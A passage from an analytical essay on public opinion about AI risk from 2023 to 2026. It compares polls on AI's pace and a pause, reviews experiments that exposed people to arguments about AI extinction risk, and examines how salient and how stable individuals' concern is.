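The AIMS survey is the fairest 2023 baseline for comparison with 2026, because its question was about the pace of AI and included a middle answer. The raw figures suggest that the share of people who think AI is moving too fast has risen by 10 to 22 points since 2023. Leaving out the undecided reduces the rise to between 0 and 14 points, assuming they would have divided like everyone else. Different organisations ran the surveys, so a rise is likely but not certain, though a large fall is very hard to reconcile with the results. Public First's figures are less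 suitable because it asked what "we" should do about AI, not whether the pace was too fast.

AIPI's 72% from July 2023 does not belong in the comparison. Next to AP-NORC's 64%, it would suggest that the public had become less worried, but the later poll gave contented respondents a separate answer. The closest match to AIPI's September question comes from a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favored rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. AIPI's split was 71% to 29%, but its argument for speed was about AI's benefits while Fox's was about a foreign rival, so the nine-point difference is hard to interpret.

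The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026 offered four options. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is higher than any 2026 figure for "too fast", but people who think AI is moving at about the right speed may still choose a mild slowdown from a list that begins with stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Both polls came during that September's alarm, just as YouGov's first pause question came during the alarm of 2023.

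The closest later equivalent of the pause question is from the summer of 2025. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the polling company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". It found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. YouGov's results from 3 April 2023 were almost identical, at 69%, 13% and 18%, and both questions cited only supporters of a pause. But Verasight asked about more powerful systems and set no time limit, so the similarity is only suggestive.

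Questions about safety rules get even larger majorities. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. 80% favored keeping the rules, 9% preferred speed, and 11% were unsure. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, while 9% were against. Slower development is a side effect in these questions, and respondents who accept it may not want it for its own sake.

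Fox News did repeat one 2023 question on regulation without changing it. It asked voters in April 2023 and January 2026 how confident they were in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and the confident share fell from 39% to 36%. Draeger presents this as growing doubt, but if both samples had about 1,000 people, the three-point drop is smaller than the margin of error for the difference, which is more than four points.

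The gap between the parties has probably changed more than overall support. Rethink Priorities found no clear political difference over a pause in April 2023, and Republicans backed AIPI's legally enforced pause by two to one that July. In YouGov's poll of early May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was advancing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll five months later, the shares were about three-quarters and only about half. Donald Trump had by then argued against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, and Republicans may have followed him. But two polls by different organisations aren't enough to establish that, and his administration had been dismissing AI safety since early 2025, more than a year before the YouGov poll.

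## Experiments that gave people arguments for and against AI risk

People see different news between one poll and the next, so we can't tell from polls alone what changed their minds. An experimenter can give people the same text and compare their answers before and after, or compare them with people who read nothing. If worry about AI depends on whatever people heard last, a few paragraphs of reassurance should remove much of that worry. But most experimenters have tested alarming texts, and measured opinion within minutes.

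### Arguments with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

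At first, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Among the people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 80 tries. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

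A short list of objections therefore seems to have turned a small rise into a fall, as one would expect if opinion followed whatever people had heard last. But AI Impacts removed the objections between polls rather than randomly assigning who saw them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Forty people is also a small sample, and counting who moved down doesn't show how far they moved. The rise in the main poll is also uncertain, because with 500 people, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 20% against 15% about 7% of the time.

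The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any arguments. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

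Few people seem to have a precise probability of doom in mind before being asked for one. The average estimate was 24% but the median was 11%, so a minority with very high answers pulled the average up. One participant rated an argument's compellingness 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. If the main poll divided its participants evenly, about 45 people read each argument, and a single change like that would shift the group's average by more than half a point. An average rise of 1.3 points is small compared with this noise.

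AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third of the eleven arguments for compellingness, but it raised risk estimates less often than most. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising them. A reader of the results pointed out that this argument mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%. Participants whose own estimates were higher may have lowered them to match, so the result could show deference to experts rather than distrust.

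### Why counting upward moves is not enough

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make the public aware of threats to human survival, tested news articles and videos in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific and showed each group of 50 a different item. Before and after seeing the item, participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

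The Observatory counted an item as effective for anyone who afterwards ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 40% of participants on average, with a range from 26% to 64%. It recorded no effect for anyone whose ranking of AI stayed the same or fell.

A measure like this can never show that a text backfired, and it gives a positive result even for a text that does nothing. Suppose 30 readers in 100 change their answers through carelessness, half of them upwards and half downwards. The text has had no effect, but its measured success rate is 15%. A researcher could correct for this by subtracting the result from a control group that read about gardening, which would also be roughly 15%. The problem matters in practice, since the Observatory's rule would have turned the 20% up and 15% down in AI Impacts' main poll into a success rate of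 20%.

The Observatory also found that the mean estimate of the probability of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is more informative than its other result because careless changes in people's answers mostly cancel out in an average. Interpreting the rise still requires a control group, because people who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find.

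Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study in April 2023, with 350 new American participants. *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that mean estimates rose by between about 4 and 11 points, depending on the item. The largest rise followed an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted AI development shut down. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The two Fox News items produced the smallest increases in concern, and fewer participants trusted Fox than trusted the other outlets. But with only seven items, we can't separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of the content.

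In the same month, participants answered a question about a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39% after participants read one article or watched one video, though it fell in one of the Fox News groups. The 24% is far below the 57% to 69% that YouGov found that April, but these participants could also answer "maybe", and 37% did. A 15-point rise is large for a few minutes' reading or viewing, but there was again no control group to measure how much of it the material caused.

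### An audience that came to hear the argument

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

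| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as would be expected if they were learning, since people who already know an argument gain little from hearing it again. Only two experts, 20% of the expert group, lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have judged their earlier knowledge by how much they had just heard.

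These people were already unusually worried about AI before anyone spoke. Their average estimate was about twice the 24% that AI Impacts found with a similar question, though the Harvard question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023. People who choose to spend an evening hearing the case that AI will kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than newcomers who would never have attended.

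The measured rise may also overstate the change within the audience itself. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, even in an anonymous survey.

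### What changed when there was a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest controlled test. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

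Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely. People who believe in a risk do not necessarily act on it, and in message tests by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people.

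Hoes and Gilardi studied whether frightening stories distract people from immediate harms. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, came closer to testing whether good news calms people. Its experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to a frightening, hopeful or mixed article. In the control group, 2% gave AI the highest rating for existential risk, 7 out of 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Even the hopeful article raised perceived risk, though by less. It described promising efforts to prevent a catastrophe but also explained how one might happen, so it was not simply reassuring. Johanna urges caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

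An experiment from before ChatGPT did include a purely positive message. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 adults from a probability panel in March 2020. One group read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many problems, another read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and a third read both sentences. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both, and 2.50 in the control group, which read neither. No group differed from the control group by more than chance could explain, although the hopeful and frightening groups did differ from each other.

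Longer texts do not always have a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to the articles' subject, that humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

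Experts' views also changed little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave 111 AI experts either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found only a minor, inconclusive shift. The experts had presumably seen most of the arguments before, as had the Harvard attendees whose views changed least.

The kind of text matters as well as its length. Tabi Ward's honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested short stories about harm from AI on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than statistics about the same danger. The study had no control group that read no story, but participants' desire to please the researchers can't easily explain the gap between the two versions,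 because both were about harm. The result fits Kuran and Sunstein's account of how striking cases spread alarm.

### How long persuasion lasts

None of these experiments on AI went back to the same people weeks later, so the best evidence on how long such effects last comes from research on other topics. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read an opinion article or not, then interviewed them again. The articles moved attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that the gap between readers and the control group shrank by about half within ten days, then changed little up to day 30.

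Most people in that study heard no organised reply. In past experiments reviewed by Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), when competing messages arrived days or weeks apart, the latest usually had the most influence because people forgot the earlier ones. Forgetting can therefore make opinion on ordinary political issues appear to follow the last signal, without a cascade. The effect also depends on researchers deciding what people read. When Druckman and colleagues let participants choose their own articles about health care, people tended to keep the opinion they had formed first.

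Forgetting does not explain YouGov's series well. If the open letter of March 2023 had faded from people's minds as the op-eds did, worry about extinction should have fallen within a couple of weeks and then levelled off. But it was unchanged a week after the first poll and clearly fell only after November 2023. New warnings in the meantime may have refreshed people's memories, but the number of warnings did not obviously drop when worry did.

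The Existential Risk Observatory has also repeatedly asked Americans to name three likely causes of human extinction before showing them any material. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory acknowledges that the measure is rough, and it surveyed only about 300 people through Prolific for the latest figure. People don't seem to have forgotten the idea after 2023, but the series has no reading between April 2024 and December 2025, so it would have missed the dip that YouGov found.

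### Is one text a strong enough signal?

A cascade can break even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes much. In the petition example, the contrary report moves the public belief by only nine points. So a small change in a stated probability doesn't rule out fragility. The question is whether the texts were as strong as that report, which is right 60% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives a rough answer. If p is the probability someone gives to a catastrophe, the odds are p/(1 − p). A signal that is right a share r of the time and points to danger multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), so

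odds after reading / odds before reading = r / (1 − r)

In AI Impacts' main poll, a rise from 24% to 25.3% increases the odds from 0.316 to 0.339. The ratio is 1.07, which makes r about 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

| Study | Mean before | Mean after | Equivalent reliability of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, no counterarguments | 24% | 25.3% | 52% |
| Kestin and Soares | 50.5% | 56.9% | 56% |
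| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 13.5% | 20.3% | 62% |

The calculation treats a whole group as one person with the average belief, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The two higher figures come from studies without a control group and are probably too high. A contrary text as weak as AI Impacts' arguments would not break the cascade in the petition example, where even a person with a negative signal would still sign. Small average effects therefore mainly show that one short text from a stranger is a weak signal, and they are poor evidence that public concern would be hard to reverse.

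Questions that ask people to choose are a better test of the model, because it predicts a sudden change in choices. YouGov's split ballot on the pause asked such a question. Mentioning the letter's critics had far less effect than the model predicts, but the sentence about them may have been as weak a signal as AI Impacts' arguments were.

The experiments are more useful for judging the size of the dip in YouGov's series. Suppose worry follows a bell curve across the public, and people tell YouGov they are concerned when their worry passes some threshold. A fall from 43% to 36% then implies that average worry dropped by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's worry and the average). The later recovery to 45% implies a rise of 0.23. If ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point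 scale, which is a guess, their headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations. Reading five headlines would then have changed people's belief, at least for a few minutes, by about as much as the whole country's average worry changed in a year.

A modest but lasting change in the balance of what people read and experienced would therefore be enough to explain both the fall and the recovery, without a cascade. To halve the share of worried people from 43%, worry would have to fall by about 0.6 standard deviations, more than three times the drop YouGov recorded. The hopeful sentence in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment raised support for AI by only about 0.1, which could have been due to chance.

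Only AI Impacts' result looks like a reversal, with 21 people lowering their estimates and 7 raising them. It suggests that stated estimates are easy to change, but many people in the same polls changed theirs without being given a reason. To test fragility properly, researchers would randomly select some people to see a well-known AI scientist argue that extinction is very unlikely, ask whether they were worried, and ask again a month later.

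## How much the concern mattered to people and whether individuals kept it

The share of people who tell a pollster they worry about AI doesn't show how much the worry matters to them. Someone who is worried may still rank AI below a dozen other problems, know little about it, doubt their own answer or be unwilling to act. Pollsters have measured salience far better than knowledge, certainty or willingness to act.

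### An issue that almost nobody named

Gallup regularly asks about 1,000 Americans by telephone to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup (2023) gives the results from March to September 2023, a period that includes the open letter and the extinction statement. Gallup had no category for AI. The closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed below 0.5% every month, so at most about five of the 1,016 people in the September sample named it. Gallup's *December Wave 1* (2023) appears to show no mentions in October or November, although the November interviews began on the first day of the Bletchley summit.

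Gallup may have counted some people with AI in mind under unemployment, which never passed 3%, or under "other non-economic" problems, which never passed 7%. Even if everyone in both categories had meant AI, it would still have ranked below poor government leadership, which at least 16% named each month.

Three years later, little had changed. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, technology was at 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026. By then, people were naming more problems each, with answers adding up to about 133%, compared with about 120% in 2023. A rise from almost nothing to 1% may therefore not mean that AI had gained on other issues.

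People often don't name their sincere fears when asked for the most important problem. In April 2023, 66% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. But between March and September that year, no more than 1% of Gallup's respondents in any month named war or the fear of war as the most important problem, and no more than 2% named Russia. A low figure for AI therefore shows that few people considered it the most important problem, but not that those who said they were worried were exaggerating.

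### Easier ways to call AI important

In the poll that Jain described for The Argument, an online magazine, voters could choose two top issues instead of one. Only 6% chose AI, although 27% thought it was likely to make humanity extinct. Most of that 27%, equal to 25% of all voters polled, did not choose AI.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. If the two answers were unrelated, 27% of the 6%, or 1.6% of voters, would have given both by chance. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a political priority. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who listed AI didn't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons.

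A question that lets people choose any number of issues produces a much higher figure. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Respondents did not have to choose AI over other issues, and more of them gave the same status to the economy (85%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

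| What people had to do | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name technology, unprompted, as the most important problem | Gallup, March–September 2023 | Under 0.5% |
| Name technology, unprompted, as the most important problem | Gallup, March–September 2026 | 1% or less |
| List AI as one of their top two issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Count AI among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026 | 35% |

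Some pollsters expect AI to become a major election issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports research by David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with the low figures. In Gallup's September 2026 results, technology, the environment and abortion are all at 1%, and guns are below that. AI could rank above guns, the environment and abortion and still be far behind the cost of living, at 13%, and poor government, at 30%.

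### What people thought of instead

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction, with 46% of respondents concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%. An act of God came sixth at 42%. Respondents could express concern about as many causes as they liked, so the ranking shows how widespread each concern was, not which one people would deal with first.

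YouGov (2023) found that when Britons thought about AI, only 17% thought first of an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. The share who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction had just risen by ten points, but the share who expected any extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

In the same survey, 64% of Britons thought their government should be making realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. That is a large increase, but 62% also wanted plans for meteorites, which few people worry much about. Support for planning was much higher for nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%).

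To learn why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why or why not. Researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and some explanations fit several.

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
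| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Even people who rejected the statement more often disputed AI's rank as a priority than denied that it could kill everyone. Because the statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, many replied that those were more serious. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half, and climate change came up often. Young adults were also more worried about extinction by AI in YouGov's polls that April, so a group can worry more about AI and still give it lower priority.

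Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know why they hold a view and may invent a reason when a researcher asks for one. Its participants again came from Prolific, and it didn't weight these answers to match the population. The order of the reasons is more informative than the exact percentages.

### What people knew, how sure they were and what they would do

Surveys of knowledge about AI have mostly relied on people's own reports. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 43% of Americans said they had heard, read or seen a great deal or a lot about AI, and 24% said only a little or nothing. Someone can hear about AI every day and still misunderstand it. Some of the people who explained their views to Rethink Priorities thought that an AI could never do anything without a human telling it to. That belief gives them a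 reason not to worry, but a single news story about a misbehaving AI agent could remove it.

The data offer less evidence of how certain people were. The 18% of Americans who were "very concerned" about extinction in April 2023 felt strongly but may not have been sure of their view. Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring certainty in an earlier survey, which asked people to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. The median answer was 15%, and 13% of people answered exactly zero. Someone who answers 15% expects humanity to survive AI but may reasonably still be worried. The estimate doesn't show whether they would change it a minute later, as about a third of AI Impacts' participants did after reading one argument. A pollster could measure certainty directly by asking people how confident they were in their answers.

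The most detailed evidence on willingness to act comes from an October 2025 test of campaign messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which warnings about AI would make Americans do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 people online. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

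Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did noticeably better only among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it ranked fourth.

This method produces a ranking, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Participants saw each message about 3,500 times in total, so sampling error is a smaller problem than the small number of messages. One odd sentence about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and three differently written messages about extinction might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues also measured what people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a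 petition.

Search data provide one measure of behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. People who were worried about extinction in 2023 evidently seldom searched for more information about it, at least in those words.

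### Low priority without weak belief

People may also neglect a danger they firmly believe in because it seems far away or because they think they can't do anything about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% said so for the next thousand years. A voter who sincerely expects AI to destroy humanity in two centuries can still vote based on food prices. In Rethink Priorities' study, people who rejected the statement gave "not yet" as a reason nearly as often as disbelief in extinction.

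Helplessness could have the same effect. YouGov reports that 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. People who think politicians can't control a technology have little reason to choose between them on that issue. In Trippenbach and colleagues' surveys in five countries in June 2025, people described technological change as something that happened to them. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the subject with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

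Trippenbach and colleagues add that the extinction messages may have failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond weakly to events unlike anything in their own lives. But they took these ideas from psychological studies of other subjects and didn't test whether any of them caused the failure. The ideas also don't easily explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, since those weapons are also frightening and beyond an individual's control. People may find the weapons more believable or, as the researchers suggest, the messages may have done better because wars and security crises were in the news at the time.

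Jain thinks distance is the main reason and expects priorities to change quickly if AI harms people they know. He compares AI with abortion, which damaged Republicans in the 2022 elections far more than earlier polls had suggested, because the Supreme Court had by then overturned Roe v. Wade. Priorities can change quickly when circumstances do. When AP-NORC (2025) let Americans name up to five priorities for the government, 43% mentioned their personal finances, up from 31% a year earlier.

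People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may give it a low priority because they think the catastrophe is far off or that the government can't prevent it, or because their belief is weak. To find out which, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect a catastrophe and whether the government could prevent it. If the first two reasons explain the low priority, those who think the danger is close and preventable should rank AI much higher than other believers do. If they also rank it near the bottom, the belief probably doesn't mean much to them.

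### How a steady total can hide changing minds

Repeated cross-sections show only net change. If the number of worried people in every 1,000 falls from 460 to 430, 30 people may have stopped worrying, or 200 may have stopped while 170 others started. As many as 890 could have changed their minds, if all 460 stopped worrying and 430 others started.

The political scientist Philip Converse made this problem famous in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less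 well.

Converse concluded that on some questions, some people had firm opinions while a large group answered more or less at random. He called the random group's answers nonattitudes, which are similar to the pseudo-opinions that Rethink Priorities warned about. People with no view may still pick an answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

Christopher Achen drew a different conclusion from the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that people could have steady views and still give unsteady answers because survey questions are vague. Someone between "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned" about AI might tick either box on a given day without changing their mind. When Achen estimated and removed this measurement error, people's underlying views turned out to be highly stable. Politically sophisticated respondents were also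 nearly as inconsistent as everyone else, so he mostly blamed the questions.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller offered an account between these two. Most people, he argued, carry around a mixture of considerations about an issue, many of them in conflict, and answer from whichever ones come to mind during the interview. Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about AI, six worrying and four reassuring, and one of them occurs to her when the pollster calls. She will report worry 60% of the time. In two interviews, she will give different answers with a probability of

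2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

If nine of her ten thoughts were worrying, the probability would be only 18%. On this account, people answer inconsistently because they are ambivalent, not because they have no thoughts on the subject. A pollster can also change the answer by bringing a thought to mind, which would explain why YouGov found more concern about extinction when it named a cause. Because Britons' first thoughts about AI were mostly about daily life, their answers to a general question about AI would depend mainly on their thoughts about jobs and society, not extinction.

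Achen and Zaller disagree partly about what to call the same variation. Achen's method treats anything that doesn't last until the next interview as error. If the woman is truly worried on Monday because she has just read about a dangerous AI, and untroubled on Friday, the method counts her Monday worry as noise. Zaller would call both answers real, though neither is her settled opinion.

In *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (2012), James Druckman and Thomas Leeper considered how national figures can hold steady when individuals are this unsteady. Researchers tend to find public opinion stable in totals but volatile in individuals, partly because individual movements in opposite directions cancel out. Another reason is that national trends usually concern issues on which people hear competing messages for years, whereas experiments often give people a single message on a subject they have hardly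 considered.

If a thousand people were like the woman with ten thoughts, about 600 would give a worried answer in every survey, even though nearly half of the thousand would switch answers between any two surveys. The total would move only if the mixture of thoughts changed across the population. People who answer at random would also produce a stable total, just as a thousand coin tosses give about 500 heads each time. Nonattitudes could therefore account for part of the 46% who were worried about extinction in April 2023, but they can't explain why the figure was ten points lower in December 2024. For it to fall that far, something must have pushed many people in the same direction.

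### The same people, four months apart

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability sample of Americans about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Of the 1,330 people in the spring survey, 1,241 took part in the summer one. The researchers asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years, but not about extinction. The share who expected a negative impact was 42% in spring and 39% in summer.

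The Annenberg Public Policy Center published the average change in these people's answers and the correlation between each person's two answers, but not the number who changed. That number can be estimated from the margin of error. Score each person +1 if they newly expected a negative impact in summer, −1 if they had stopped expecting one, and 0 if they gave the same answer. Squaring the scores gives 1 for everyone who changed and 0 for everyone else. The more people changed, the more the scores vary, and the wider the margin of error around the average change becomes. So

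share who changed = (margin / 1.96)² × n / design effect + (average change)²

For AI's impact on the country, the average change was −1.4 points, with a margin of 3.7. With the survey's design effect of 1.67, the result is

(0.037 / 1.96)² × 1,241 / 1.67 + 0.014² = 0.265

About 27% of people therefore changed their answer in four months, while the total moved by one or two points. The 27% figure depends on the design effect, which could differ between changes in answers and the survey as a whole. A design effect of 1.4 would give 32%, and 2 would give 22%. The correlation of 0.64 gives a similar estimate of 28%, if views follow a bell curve and the question splits the public in half.

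| Answer | Spring | Summer | Average change among the same people | Estimated share who changed | Started giving this answer | Stopped giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points | 26% | 19% | 7% |

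The last three columns are estimates from the published margins. They suggest that about a third of the people who expected AI to harm the country in spring gave a different answer by summer, while nearly as many others came to expect harm. Most of those who stopped expecting harm probably didn't become enthusiasts, since moving from "somewhat negative" to equal amounts of positive and negative, or to "not sure", counts as a change.

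The question about data centres shows a real shift in opinion. About the same share of people changed their answers as on AI's general impact, but nearly three moved towards opposition for every one who moved away. On general impact, the movements almost cancelled out. Americans could evidently change their minds about AI quickly in the summer of 2026, and they did so about data centres that might be built near them.

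If everybody had answered at random in proportions that matched the two totals, about 48% would have changed their answers, compared with the 27% who did. On Converse's theory, 27% would mean that a little over half the public answered at random and the rest never changed their answers. On Achen's, it could mean that everybody had a fixed view but found the answer options vague. Even people's reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66 between the two surveys, barely higher than the 0.64 for their views of AI's impact on the country. Some people's use must really have changed, but part of the inconsistency in both cases probably comes from choosing between options like "a few times" and "many times".

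A third interview would help distinguish lasting change in people's views from fluctuation. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring interviews is always 0.64. If people are changing their minds at a steady rate, and the questions measure their views perfectly, the correlation between the first and third interviews should fall to 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. If nobody is changing and all the inconsistency is measurement error, it should stay at 0.64. Converse used this reasoning when he compared 1956 with 1960. A third interview can't distinguish Converse's theory from Achen's, however, because both predict that the correlation will stay level.

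No comparable figures seem to have been published for 2023, either for worry about extinction or for general concern. Pew could probably produce them for general concern, because its December 2022 and August 2023 polls surveyed mostly the same people. Its totals show only that at least 14% of adults changed their answer, give or take sampling error. YouGov found 46% worried about extinction in April 2023 and 45% in April 2026, so anywhere from 1% to 91% of people could have started or stopped worrying.

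If people's answers about extinction are about as changeable as the answers in the Annenberg survey, the dip in 2024 could have happened without an unusual number of people changing their answers. When 27 people in every 100 change their answer between two polls, the total stays level if about 13 or 14 move each way. Worry falls by seven points, as it did between November 2023 and December 2024, if 17 stop worrying and 10 start.
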